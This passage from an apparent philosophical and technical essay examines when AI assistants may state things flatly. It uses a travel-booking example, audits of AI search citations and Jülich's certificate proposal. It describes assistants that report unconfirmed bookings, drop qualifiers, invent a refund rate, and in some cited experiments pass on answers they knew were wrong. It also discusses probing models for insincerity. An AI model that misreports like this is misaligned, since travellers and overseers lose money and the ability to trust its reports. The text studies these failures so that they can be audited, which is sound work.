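The left side is the average loss from skipping the check. Suppose the rule about free changes has a 97% probability of being right, and a check costs €1, mostly in waiting time. One traveller would pay a €10 fee if the rule were wrong. The average loss is 0.03 × €10 = €0.30, which is less than €1, so the assistant may state the rule flatly. Another traveller is about to pay €400 for a hotel room that she can't cancel, and will lose the money if she can't afford to change her flight. Her average loss is 0.03 × €400 = €12,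 so the assistant should check first or make clear that it hasn't.

The evidence and the sentence are the same in both cases. With these figures, a check becomes worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds about €33. To skip the check, the first traveller needs the rule to be more than 90% likely to be correct, and the second needs it to be more than 99.75% likely.

Waiting can change the result, as it does for the man with the furniture. Suppose the check takes ten minutes, and the hotel room's price will rise by €40 in five minutes. The check would then cost the second traveller about €40, which is more than €12, so the assistant may answer at once. It should still add "I haven't confirmed this", which takes no time.

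The rule can give the wrong result if the assistant's estimates are wrong. If pages like this one are actually right only 90% of the time, the average loss in the €10 case rises to €1, and the flat statement no longer passes. The loss is also hard to estimate because it depends on the listener's plans, which the assistant may not know.

More seriously, the rule can't be the whole norm. If 999 out of 1,000 seat requests succeed and a failure would cost the traveller €400, the average loss is €0.40, so the rule allows the assistant to say "your new seat is booked" when nobody has checked her booking. If she asked why her request couldn't be the one that failed, the assistant would have no answer. Hinchman's lottery case suggests that the norm must require such an answer as well as a low expected loss.

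The calculation also depends on whose money is counted, because the operator pays for the check but the traveller bears the loss from a mistake. Across 1,000 travellers in the position of the one booking the hotel, checking would cost €1,000 and save them about €12,000, but an operator that counted only its own expenses would skip the check to save €1,000. A norm based on the listener's reliance has to count her losses whether or not the operator has to refund them.

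### How people rely on AI answers

An assistant can name the fare page instead of checking the fare, which seems easier, and leave the traveller to decide whether to look at the page. This attribution protects her only if she does look, or at least becomes more careful, and there is some evidence that people often don't.

In the 2026 study *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 people in Germany AI-generated answers to political questions about the 2024 European elections and let them choose whether to verify each answer. The researchers varied several features of the answers at once, including whether they cited sources and whether they carried a notice advising users to verify them. Neither feature significantly raised the probability that people chose to verify, and highly credible sources lowered it. People were more likely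 to verify an answer if they already doubted it.

The experiment measured what people chose to do about election questions in a survey, and a traveller with €400 at stake may be more careful. The result about credible sources isn't necessarily bad either, because it can be sensible to check less when the source is good, provided that it supports the answer. Sohn et al. (2025) summarise earlier research in which about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations failed to support the answer they accompanied, and displaying a citation could raise trust even when the source was irrelevant. Users who checked and found a mismatch reported much lower trust.

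When an assistant drops "on most fares", adding a link to the airline's page could therefore make matters worse. The traveller could use the link to find the missing restriction, but she may also see the airline's name and decide she needn't check. An attributed statement is still easier to defend than an unattributed one, but a speaker who cares about the listener's reliance must do more than name the source if she can foresee that the listener will treat the two alike.

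People's reliance also depends on factors unrelated to evidence. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 450 participants to measure when people rely on a language model's answer. When the answer began with an emphatically polite phrase such as "I'm happy to help!", participants thought the model more competent and relied on it 30% more. They also relied on models 10% more for questions involving calculation.

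Both findings bear on "Your refund is €412". The question sounds like arithmetic, so the traveller may be readier to accept the answer, although the 80% is more likely to be wrong than the multiplication. A cheerful greeting may make her readier still, even though it tells her nothing about her fare. The greeting does not affect whether the statement is proper under the knowledge norm or Lackey's norm, but it does under a reliance-responsive norm, because an operator who knows that politeness makes people less careful has a reason to tone it down or check more.

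In a preregistered experiment with a sample representative of the US population, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that participants trusted generative search less than traditional search on average, so people aren't simply credulous about AI systems. Relying on chatbots doesn't generally leave people misinformed either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that about one in eight British voters had turned to chatbots for answers around the 2024 general election. It also found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues learned roughly as much as people who used search engines. The norm therefore gives no reason to discourage reliance in general, but listeners who can't see which answers are weak will rely on those too.

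### Whether a machine can owe anything

A norm about what speakers owe listeners seems to need a speaker who can owe something. An article in The Conversation notes that you might feel betrayed by a friend who carelessly let your tulips die, but that it would be a mistake to feel betrayed by an automatic sprinkler that failed to come on. Hinchman, in *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?*, writes that when we trust someone's testimony, we rely on her attitude to our reliance on her. If the travel assistant has no such attitude, a traveller who trusts it in this sense makes the same mistake as someone who feels betrayed by a sprinkler.

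Hinchman's reply to a similar worry about children doesn't help the assistant, because it still requires a speaker who has the complicated intentions that his theory of telling involves. The worry is that a small child can't recognise those intentions, yet adults obviously tell children things. Hinchman answers that the child can recognise the speaker's authority without working out her intentions, and that adults treat the child as a fuller participant than he is because this is how he becomes one.

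*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues from our own practice. If we treat a system's outputs as claims that people can challenge and the system can take back, we already hold them to norms, and we need a principled reason to stop when it suits us. This is a fair point about consistency, but the obligations it supports fall on the people who judge what the system says, and it doesn't follow that the system owes them anything.

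A better reply is that the obligation falls on the organisation offering the AI system. Clark argues that organisations can recognise, reason about and act on the obligations that come from inviting people to rely on them. An airline that offers its assistant as a way to find out the fare rules has plausibly made that invitation. Clark is less hopeful about how businesses behave, since they often put economic reasons first. The operator that skips a €1 check is a small example. Like the proxy view, this reply also doesn't cover cases where no organisation has offered to take responsibility for the answer.

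Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, draws a stricter conclusion from that possibility. Journalists and experts usually answer for their statements afterwards, through corrections, legal liability and damage to their reputations, but a machine's verdict may reach the public without anyone clearly answerable for it in these ways. Jülich therefore thinks that in high-stakes matters people must be able to identify and challenge the grounds for the verdict when the machine gives it. By high stakes he means effects on public debate, health, legal status, liberty and comparable interests, so an ordinary refund would probably not qualify. He leaves responsibility with people and institutions, and adds that accepting responsibility doesn't by itself supply grounds. An airline could promise to honour every figure its assistant gives without knowing where the 80% came from.

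Part of the norm still applies even if nobody owes the traveller anything. Weiner's penalty is losing the power to make people believe you, and listeners can take that power from a machine even if the loss doesn't matter to the machine. An engineer can also ask whether an assistant checks more when more depends on its answer, without taking a view on moral obligation. The traveller has no reason to object if someone who thinks that only a being with obligations can follow a norm calls this a design standard instead.

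### Whether assertion needs a norm of its own

Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, thinks that philosophers have used a special norm of assertion to explain what an ordinary norm of action already explains. Asserting is an action, and people shouldn't act on badly supported beliefs. In 2017, the British prime minister Theresa May called an early election to increase her majority, and lost her majority instead. A critic could say that she shouldn't have called it without better evidence that she would gain seats. That criticises the act as well as the belief, but nobody infers that there is a special norm of calling elections. Similarly, if a tourist asks you the way to the station and you say "It's round the corner", you are acting on a belief about where it is, and you shouldn't have said it if that belief is poorly supported.

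Greenberg doesn't take sides on how good a belief has to be before someone may assert it. Anyone who thinks that assertion requires knowledge can say that action in general requires it, and the usual evidence from lottery tickets and the question "How do you know?" will fit equally well. A requirement of truth or of justification can likewise be extended to action in general. He also rejects an easier way of doing without a special norm of assertion, which is to say that bad assertions are bad because they mislead people. Misleading someone is a moral fault, and he agrees with Williamson that an assertion can also be at fault because the speaker's grounds are too weak.

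Greenberg directly challenges reliance-responsive norms in his treatment of stakes. In an example from Jessica Brown, Sally has read the timetable and believes that the next train is an express. She would prefer an express but can manage without one, so she may board. A stranger then tells her that he must catch an express, and now it seems that she shouldn't just tell him that this is one. Brown concludes that assertion and action have different standards. Greenberg replies that boarding a train and advising a stranger are two different actions, and that more depends on the second, so the same general norm requires better evidence for it.

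The cost-of-error rule fits this reply very well because its formula is not specific to speech. A pharmacist could use it to decide whether to recheck a label before handing over a packet. To the extent that a reliance-responsive norm consists of "check more when the listener has more to lose", Greenberg seems right that it is just ordinary care.

His explanation fits the assistant less well, because it covers only sincere assertions in which the speaker acts on a belief in what she says, and the assistant may have no beliefs. Greenberg's comments on Stella, the creationist who teaches evolution, suggest how he might respond. He thinks her lesson may be appropriate because of her duties as a teacher, not her relation to the evidence. One could similarly appeal to the airline's duties to its customers, or to its belief that the assistant is accurate, which it acts on by putting the assistant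 on its website. If nobody has tested the assistant, the airline shouldn't act on that belief. But this criticism of the decision to deploy the assistant applies equally to everything the assistant says, while the traveller is complaining about one sentence.

General norms of action can probably explain the duty to correct mistakes too. Someone who realises she has left a ladder across a dark path should go back and move it, and a false statement that somebody is still relying on is a similar hazard. These norms don't as easily explain why the traveller in particular may ask "How do you know?" and expect an answer. Someone who nearly trips over the ladder can demand that its owner move it, but has no obvious claim to hear why the owner thought the path was clear.

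Greenberg's account of swearing may fill this gap. He denies that swearing to something requires better evidence than asserting it. He suggests that swearing differs because the speaker stakes her reputation and gives her audience a greater right to complain, much as a promise does. If speech acts can confer such rights, plain assertion could confer a smaller one, which is roughly Hinchman and Moran's view. Greenberg could accept this without giving up his conclusion, because he is arguing against a special rule about how much evidence a speaker needs. Ordinary care would then determine how much a speaker should check, and the traveller would have a right to an answer because somebody told her that changes were free.

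## Which norms can be checked from outside the system

If the traveller may ask how the assistant knows that changes are free, somebody must be able to check the answer. Engineers faced this problem in the 1990s, when they wrote a norm of assertion into the messages programs send each other.

### A belief norm for software

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, wanted programs from different makers to be able to work together. The standard that FIPA (2002) published defines 22 kinds of message, including "request", "refuse" and "inform". Program *i* may inform program *j* of a proposition φ only if

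Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ).

Bᵢφ means that *i* believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that *j* believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that *j* leans one way without being sure. The sender, *i*, must believe φ and must not think that the receiver, *j*, already has an opinion about it. The intended effect is that *j* comes to believe φ too.

The second half of the condition mostly distinguishes the message types. For example, a sender who thinks the receiver is unsure about φ should use "confirm" instead. The first half is a norm of assertion. It requires the sender to believe φ, but φ needn't be true and the sender needs no evidence for it. A booking agent that believes a seat is booked may therefore inform the assistant of it, but Stella, the creationist teacher, couldn't inform her pupils that humans evolved, because she doesn't believe it.

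The standard also covers relaying, where one program asks a second to inform a third of something. In what FIPA calls strong proxying, the second program must believe the content before sending it. In weak proxying it needn't believe the content, but then it can't directly inform the third program of it. It could presumably still report that the first program believes it, so the distinction is close to the one between flat and attributed statements.

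The message types would also have helped in the case of the traveller's seat. A program sends "agree" to signal that it intends to carry out another program's request. If the airline's system had answered the seat request with "agree", the booking agent could have reported a booking only by ignoring the message type.

### Beliefs that an observer can't see

Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked for rules that an independent observer could tell were being followed. Anyone can check that an "inform" message has the right format, but it is much harder to check that the sender believed its content. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, explains that nobody knew how to attribute such beliefs to programs in general.

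Singh (1999) made the same complaint and proposed basing the meaning of messages on social commitments. Organisations build agents differently, so there is no uniform method for determining what the agents believe. A developer might store sentences in a list labelled "beliefs", but the label wouldn't show that the program uses them as beliefs, and a program without such a list might behave in exactly the same way.

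A commitment is easier to check because it is public. If the message "seat booked" commits the booking agent to the claim that there is a seat, an auditor can compare the message with the airline's records and look for a later correction. Engineers don't need a new message format for this, since Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) defined a set of messages by their effects on commitments while keeping the syntax compatible with the existing standard.

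But a booking agent could guess, promptly retract every wrong guess, and so meet all its commitments. Like the commitment theories of assertion, this approach covers what a speaker must do after making a statement, so it needs a further rule about what grounds the speaker must have for making it.

Wooldridge supplies such a rule without mentioning beliefs. Let *g* be a possible state of the whole system, including everything outside program *i*, and write *g* ~ᵢ *g′* if *i*'s own internal state is the same in *g* and *g′*. Then

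*i* knows φ in *g* if and only if φ is true in every possible state *g′* with *g* ~ᵢ *g′*.

If the booking agent writes "seat booked" both when it has requested a seat and when the booking has been confirmed, the assistant's context is the same in both cases, so the assistant doesn't know that the seat is booked. It would know if the agent wrote this only after a confirmation and confirmations were never wrong.

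This matches Williamson's norm in these two cases, but it is stricter than most people's idea of knowledge. If the reservation system shows the wrong status one time in 500, there is always a possible state in which the message is the same but the seat doesn't exist, so by this definition the assistant never knows that anyone has a seat. To apply the definition, an auditor must also describe everything the programs can do and prove that they send "inform" only when they know. That is feasible for a small program with a few fixed messages, but nobody has a comparable description of which sentence a large language model will write in each context.

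### Looking inside a model

In interpretability experiments by Marks and Tegmark, shifting a model's internal activity made it treat false statements as true, which suggests that some models have states that work a little like beliefs. An auditor could train a probe, a simple program that reads such a state, and run it while the assistant writes "Your new seat is booked". If the probe indicated that the model treats the sentence as false, that would be some evidence of insincerity.

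This weakens the claim that a program contains nothing an auditor could read as a belief, but much of the older argument still holds. Singh's complaint about uniformity still applies, because a probe built for one model may not work on another, or on the next version of the same one. A probe trained on facts about geography may also fail on a seat that the model has encountered only in the current conversation. The auditor also needs access to the model's internal activity, which the traveller doesn't have and a developer may refuse to give, so the check requires the developer's cooperation and can't be done from outside.

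Even a perfect probe would establish only whether the assistant was sincere. None of the mistakes in the travel example is a lie. The assistant may "believe" the booking agent's message, the 80% and the unrestricted rule about changes, and a belief norm would then permit all three statements. A probe would be more useful for agents like those in Yang and colleagues' experiments, some of which wrote down the right answer and passed on the wrong one, although their written reasoning already showed the discrepancy.

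### What an auditor would need

The most useful evidence for checking the other norms is a provenance record, a log that links each statement to the tool output, document or message it came from. The other evidence needed depends on the norm.

| Norm | What the auditor has to establish | Useful evidence | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (the "inform" rule) | The system believed p | Readings of the model's internal activity | Whether the readings measure belief |
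| Knowledge | p was true, and the system got it by a reliable route | The airline's records, results for many similar statements, reruns with altered tool results | Errors in the airline's own records |
| Reasonableness | The evidence available when the system spoke made p likely | The exact pages, results and messages it received, with dates | What the model had learned in training |
| Reliance | The system took care that suited the listener's purpose, and somebody corrected mistakes | The conversation, the checks it ran, later messages to the listener | Plans the listener never mentioned |

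Truth is sometimes the easiest thing to check. The traveller can compare "Your refund is €412" with the money that arrives in her account. Reliability is harder to check because a single statement isn't enough to judge it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the assistant's seat confirmations are wrong, an auditor would need to check about 300 randomly chosen confirmations and find no errors. If 1% were wrong, the chance that *n* confirmations would all be right is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. The confirmations must all come from the same booking agent and the same version of the assistant, so the auditor has to start again if either is updated.

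An auditor applying the reasonableness norm should reconstruct the information the assistant had when it made the statement and ignore how things turned out. The log therefore has to contain the text the assistant retrieved and the time it retrieved it. A link to the fare page isn't enough, because the airline may have since corrected the page. An auditor who follows the link would then see the new rule and might blame the assistant for misreporting a page it summarised correctly.

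With that text, the auditor can check whether the assistant's sentence follows from the source (researchers measure this as faithfulness) and then whether the source was credible. The log should also include results the assistant received but didn't use. Otherwise, an operator could keep only the page that supports the answer.

Much of the evidence about reliance is in the conversation, where the traveller may have mentioned a hotel she couldn't cancel. The duty to correct mistakes is the easiest norm to check. If the airline rejected the seat on Tuesday and the traveller heard about it on Friday, two dated messages are enough to establish the delay. But a company can correct a statement only if it has a record of who received it, so this norm requires the company to keep more information about its customers than the other norms do.

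The company that operates the assistant holds nearly all of these records, so most of the checks are external to the model but not to the company. Outsiders can test the assistant with their own questions, but they can judge what it told this traveller only if the company keeps the log and shares it.

### Certificates and three answers

Jülich argues that in high-stakes matters, an AI system may affirm or deny a claim only if it has a certificate, a record of the grounds for the claim that an auditor can check and an affected person can contest. Otherwise, the system must return "Undetermined".

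He takes the idea from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who wouldn't say that a mathematical object exists until somebody had constructed an example, or that it doesn't exist until somebody had shown that an example would lead to a contradiction. For instance, nobody has proved that the digit 7 appears infinitely often in π, or that it doesn't, so Brouwer wouldn't assert even that one of the two must be true. Jülich adopts the requirement to show grounds for an assertion, but not Brouwer's theory of mathematical truth.

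An operator has to publish in advance which questions the system covers, which sources count, which thresholds apply, and how much computing the system may use. A certificate is good enough only if an auditor can verify it by a fixed procedure, it concerns the case in question, and it settles the claim one way or the other. A genuine committee report about a different oil lease, for instance, fails the second requirement. There must also be a way to challenge the evidence, the standard, or how the standard divides the claim into parts.

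A claim can have one of three statuses. "Licensed assertion" means the system has adequate certificates for the claim and none against it, and "licensed denial" means the reverse. If the system has certificates for neither side or for both, the status is "undetermined", and the system must add the reason, such as missing evidence, an exhausted computing budget or a conflict between certificates.

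These statuses describe what the system is entitled to say, and a true claim can have the status "Undetermined". They differ from the confidence cut-offs that many systems use, which a developer can lower to get more answers if they accept more errors. A model that is 97% confident but has no certificate must still return "Undetermined". It also may not write "It is likely that..." if readers will take that as a verdict.

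### The $500,000 threshold

In Jülich's fictional example, citizens ask a chatbot called Tooth Social whether a cabinet secretary, Brat Fable, engaged in serious corruption when he leased federal oil reserves. Under the declared standard, the claim has six parts that must all be true: Fable held office, he granted the leases, the terms were favourable, he received a benefit, the benefit was worth at least $500,000, and he granted the terms in exchange for it.

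At first the records establish only that Fable held office and granted the leases. The incomplete documents put the value of the alleged benefit between $300,000 and $800,000, which doesn't settle whether it exceeds the $500,000 threshold. Tooth Social returns "Undetermined" and lists what is missing. Later, a congressional committee concludes from subpoenaed documents and sworn testimony that Fable took payments in exchange for favourable terms. The new records put the value between $760,000 and $840,000. Since even the lowest figure is above the threshold and the other parts now have support too, Tooth Social may assert that he engaged in serious corruption under the declared standard.

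A citizen who accepts the committee's findings can still ask who chose the $500,000 threshold, and why, because a different threshold could change the verdict. With a threshold of $800,000, the same records would leave the claim undetermined. With a threshold of $900,000, they would show that this benefit was too small, but Tooth Social still couldn't deny the corruption. One exchange that meets the standard is enough to affirm the claim, so denying it would require ruling out every other exchange in which Fable might have received a large enough benefit.

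An innocent official may therefore remain "Undetermined" indefinitely, and people may read that as suspicion. Jülich suggests that such systems should also assess specific allegations, each naming one official act and one payment. A record showing that Fable never received that payment would then refute the allegation, though it wouldn't rule out other corruption.

### What a guaranteed yes or no would take

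Jülich's design lemma concerns a system specified to give a certified yes or no to every question it covers. If the system meets this specification, it provides a procedure that decides every such question and shows the grounds for the answer. The proof constructs this procedure, which puts the question to the system, searches the system's record for the certificate behind the verdict, and returns both.

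The proof assumes that the record is finite and that the checks on each certificate always reach a result within the system's budget. It also assumes that a certificate for a claim establishes it and a certificate against a claim refutes it. If no procedure of this kind exists for some set of questions, no system can answer all of them with a certified yes or no.

Suppose a company promises certified answers to "Is my seat booked?", but one airline's reservation system sometimes doesn't respond. If the company guessed or treated silence as a no, some of its verdicts would have no grounds. It could stop taking questions about that airline, which would keep the promise but narrow its scope. If a seat counted as a high-stakes matter, Jülich would want the company to keep taking the questions and return "Undetermined" when the system doesn't respond.

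The lemma nearly restates its assumptions, and Jülich himself is more interested in the design choices it rules out than in the proof. It also has little bearing on most relayed statements. A committee report can be wrong, so it doesn't establish corruption in the way the lemma requires, and Jülich doesn't claim that the lemma covers the Fable case. An outdated fare page has the same weakness. For claims like these, the duty to return "Undetermined" rests only on the argument that people must be able to contest a verdict's grounds.

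### Questions that go unanswered

A standard with many parts leaves many true claims unconfirmed. Suppose all six parts of a corruption claim are true, and each has an independent 90% chance of being adequately documented. The chance that the system can affirm the claim is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so it would return "Undetermined" for nearly half of the corrupt officials.

A citizen who has to vote before the committee reports gets a list of established facts, which Jülich allows if each has its own certificate, but no estimate of how likely the corruption is. This restraint seems defensible for an accusation against a named person, but it is harder to accept in health, which he also counts as high-stakes. A patient who asks late at night whether two drugs are safe together needs more than "Undetermined". Jülich would probably answer that this status doesn't determine what to do, and that institutions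 can adopt a cautious default. The assistant could then decline to say whether the drugs are safe together and still advise the patient not to combine them before speaking to a pharmacist.

People whose records are incomplete or inaccurate will also get "Undetermined" more often, and if a benefits office has to decide by a legal deadline, this can delay their benefits or exclude them. Jülich wants operators to track how often each group gets this answer and guarantee a quick route to human review. An operator can lower the overall rate by finding more evidence or by declaring the hard questions out of scope, so a low rate isn't necessarily a good sign.

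Certificates may also do less for ordinary users than he hopes. Knor and colleagues found that cited sources didn't make people significantly more likely to verify an answer, and he takes this as a reason to demand grounds before a verdict reaches the public. But people who ignore a cited source will probably ignore a certificate too. The requirement can still protect them if auditors and journalists read the certificates, and everyone benefits when the system withholds an unsupported verdict.

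### Who sets the standard

Jülich leaves thresholds and rules of evidence to legal, democratic or professional bodies. A certificate shows that the system applied their standard, but not that the standard is fair. If Fable's allies controlled the committee, its finding might still count under the declared rules, and the certificate would give it undeserved authority. A citizen could see that the verdict depended on the committee and challenge it, but she would need other institutions willing to listen.

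The difficulty arises sooner with commercial assistants, because the company would normally write the standard for its own product. It could declare that a message from the booking agent is sufficient evidence of a booking, and every seat confirmation would then come with a valid certificate. For high-stakes systems, Jülich requires outside auditing and control over changes to the rules, without which a certificate shows only that the company followed rules it chose.

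### Certifying the claim or its source

When a claim comes from another source, it is easy to certify the source without certifying that it supports the claim. A digital signature could prove that a fare page belongs to the airline, but not that the page supports "changes are free until 24 hours before departure". If the rule covers only most fares, the page doesn't support that claim. Jülich recognises this problem and requires a check whenever a certificate relies on a prose document. The check must be independent of the model that extracted the claim, and must confirm that the document supports the claim for the case in question. An accountable person can do this, or the institution can publish its finding in a structured form.

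That check would catch the missing "on most fares", but it wouldn't show that the page is right. How much this matters depends on the kind of source, because some records help to make a claim true. If having a seat just means having a confirmed entry in the airline's reservation system, a certificate containing that entry certifies the booking itself. If the airline is legally bound by the conditions it published on the day of purchase, a copy of those conditions settles what the traveller may do.

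Other sources can't make a claim true by reporting it. A travel blog doesn't make changes free, and a committee's finding doesn't make a secretary corrupt. A certificate based on such a source can establish what the source reports and that the declared standard accepts it, but not that the report is true. Jülich words Tooth Social's verdict on Fable accordingly. It begins "On the current public record" and names the committee's finding among its grounds.

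By the same reasoning, a certificate for the refund would support the amount if it contained both a rerun of 0.80 × 515 and the fare condition that sets the 80%. A certificate with just the calculator's output would support only the multiplication. For the seat, the booking agent's message certifies only that the agent sent it. The assistant would need the entry in the reservation system to certify anything more.

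## Testing whether agents pass statements on faithfully

An auditor can test an assistant that issues no certificates, provided that its log is complete. The test compares the assistant's answers with what its tools and sources returned, so it measures faithfulness and not truth. It has five steps:

1. Log every tool result, retrieved page and message from another agent, word for word and with the time.
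2. Split the assistant's answer into single claims.
3. Match each claim to the logged text it came from.
4. Judge whether that text supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
5. Check whether the doubts, dates and attributions in the source are still there in the answer.

The log should include both the tool's raw result and the text the model read, because software called a formatter often converts the first into the second. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) discusses formatters that misdescribe what the tool did. Suppose the reservation system returns a code for "request received" and the formatter renders it as "seat booked". If the assistant repeats this, a judge who sees only the formatted text will find nothing wrong.

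*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, gives rules for splitting answers into claims. Each claim must state one proposition, make sense on its own, match the summary, and be about the world rather than a source. An auditor of relayed statements should drop the last rule. If the assistant wrote "According to the fare page, changes are free" and the auditor's software shortened this to "Changes are free", the judge would assess a claim the assistant never made.

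For the fourth step, the rubric in *ParaAgent* (2026) counts a claim as faithful only if the visible results support its entity, source, date, value, relationship, status and material qualifiers. "Your new seat is booked" gets the status wrong if the log shows only a request. "Changes are free until 24 hours before departure" leaves out a qualifier, because the page limits the rule to most fares.

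The fifth step is separate because a claim can pass the fourth and still leave out something important, such as the date of an old page.

Checking whether the claim follows from the source, and the source from the claim, helps to catch lost restrictions. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, call two claims equivalent if each follows from the other. If the original follows from the new version but not the reverse, the new version is stronger, and they label it "expanded". The assistant's rule about changes is expanded because it leaves out "on most fares".

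### Three rates

Auditors usually summarise the verdicts with some version of these rates:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

unsupported-claim rate = claims that nothing in the log supports / claims checked

Suppose an answer makes ten factual statements and attaches one citation to each of eight of them. Six of the citations support their statements, so recall is 6/10 and precision is 6/8. If other pages in the log support three of the other four statements, the unsupported-claim rate is 1/10. An operator could raise precision to 100% by removing the two bad citations, without giving readers any more support.

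The choice of denominator also matters in real audits. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and checked the AI Overviews it returned. They estimate that a cited page supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check. But the overviews also contained 4,996 factual statements with no citation. If we count those as failures, the share with a supporting citation falls to about 40%.

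### How automated judges err

Nobody can read tens of thousands of claims by hand, so researchers use language models or smaller classifiers as judges. Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier called HallOumi, which accepted only 47.1% of the cited statements. They then judged 100 statements themselves and found HallOumi too strict. Their figures imply that it accepted 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported (76.1%), and 3 of the 33 that people didn't (9.1%). If *s* is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should accept a share of

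0.761*s* + 0.091(1 − *s*).

Setting this equal to 0.471 gives *s* ≈ 0.567, their corrected figure. The correction is based on only 100 statements, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%.

The judge in the Washington University audit made the opposite mistake. Its verdicts matched people's in 98 of 100 cases and were too generous in the other two. But only 40 of those 100 verdicts were "supported", compared with 89% of all verdicts in the audit, so the check gives only a rough estimate of how many unsupported claims the judge missed.

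Software can also lose claims before a judge sees them. From 100 overviews, the model that split the text into claims produced 1,379, of which only 24 were faulty, but it missed 273 facts.

### An audit of twenty claims

Suppose an auditor takes 20 unhedged claims from the travel assistant's answers about one trip and checks them against both the assistant's log and the facts.

| | True | False | Total |
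|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from the log | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Doesn't follow from the log | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Of the 20 claims, 17 (85%) are faithful to their sources. Only 15 (75%) are true, because three of the faithful claims repeat a source's mistake and one of the unsupported claims happens to be right. At most 14 claims (70%), those both faithful and true, could count as known. The number may be lower, since a source can also be right by luck.

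The auditor's verdict on a claim depends on the norm. In the table below, the booking agent reported a booking when it had only sent a request, though its messages are usually right. The traveller's ticket allows free changes. She is owed 70% of her fare, not the 80% the assistant assumed without a source. The hotel allows free cancellation only until six this evening, and she has said she will decide tomorrow.

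| Flat claim | Follows from the log? | True? | Knowledge norm | Reasonableness norm | Reliance-responsive norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your new seat is booked" | Yes | No | Broken | Met | Broken if she is about to leave for the airport and a check was easy |
| "Changes are free until 24 hours before departure" | No | Yes | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| "Your refund is €412" | No | No | Broken | Broken | Broken |
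| "You can still cancel your hotel for free" | Yes | Yes | Met | Met | Broken |

An operator that reports only faithfulness would count the first claim as a success, although the traveller has no seat. One that reports only truth would count the second as a success, although the assistant will mislead the next customer whose fare the rule doesn't cover. Neither score would show that the assistant left out the hotel deadline, which the traveller is about to miss.

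The faithfulness score also depends on how much of the chain the auditor can see. With the booking agent's log, the auditor would find that the agent reported "seat booked" on the basis of "request received". The score for the two agents together would then be 16/20, even though the assistant behaved the same way.

Twenty claims are too few to judge an assistant by. If they were a random sample, 17 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 62% and 97%.

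### Citations in AI search

For news, the main evidence is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part. In May and June 2025 they put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

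They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. These included missing sources, sources that didn't support the answer, and wrong or unverifiable claims about where information came from. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact and attributed it to Radio France. The link it gave led to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

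The share of the BBC's own answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since an earlier round of testing. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that a Polish replication got similar results in January 2026. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Those figures are for free products from a year earlier and shouldn't be read as the error rate of current models.

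The EBU figures are rates per answer, so they look worse than rates per claim. If an answer contains ten claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, there is a 40% chance that at least one is unsupported.

The Washington University audit reports rates per claim and per overview. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. Of the 98,020 claims they checked, 7.0% appeared in no cited source, 2.7% contradicted one, and 1.4% had cited sources that disagreed with each other. In total, 11% of the claims lacked proper support, and 41.9% of the overviews were fully supported. Each overview had about 13 claims on average, so if claims failed independently of each other, only about 22% of overviews would be fully supported. The failures must therefore cluster in some overviews.

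According to a summary by WashU (2026), the researchers treat the 11% as an upper limit. Their software couldn't read social media posts and videos. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would be about 5.3%. Some correct forecasts also looked invented because weather pages changed between the overview and the check.

Google has said that its overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". An 89% support rate is higher than earlier audits found for some other AI search systems. But about 2,600 claims still contradict a page Google cited for them, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell which ones.

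The two audits of Google disagree on health questions. The Washington University researchers found support for 94.8% of health claims, while Agnoli and colleagues found it for only 56.7% of cited statements. Some of the difference probably comes from the questions, since Agnoli and colleagues used long, detailed ones written to test medical chatbots. The Washington University audit also accepted support from any page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues required it from a page cited for that statement. An overview that attaches good sources to the wrong sentences would therefore do well only in the first audit.

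Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no relationship between accuracy and support from the cited pages (ρ = 0.01). Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. The model may have answered from what it learned in training and found citations afterwards, though the study can't establish this. If so, readers who check the citations learn whether another source agrees with the claims, but not why the model made them.

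### Wrong answers, old dates and missing warnings

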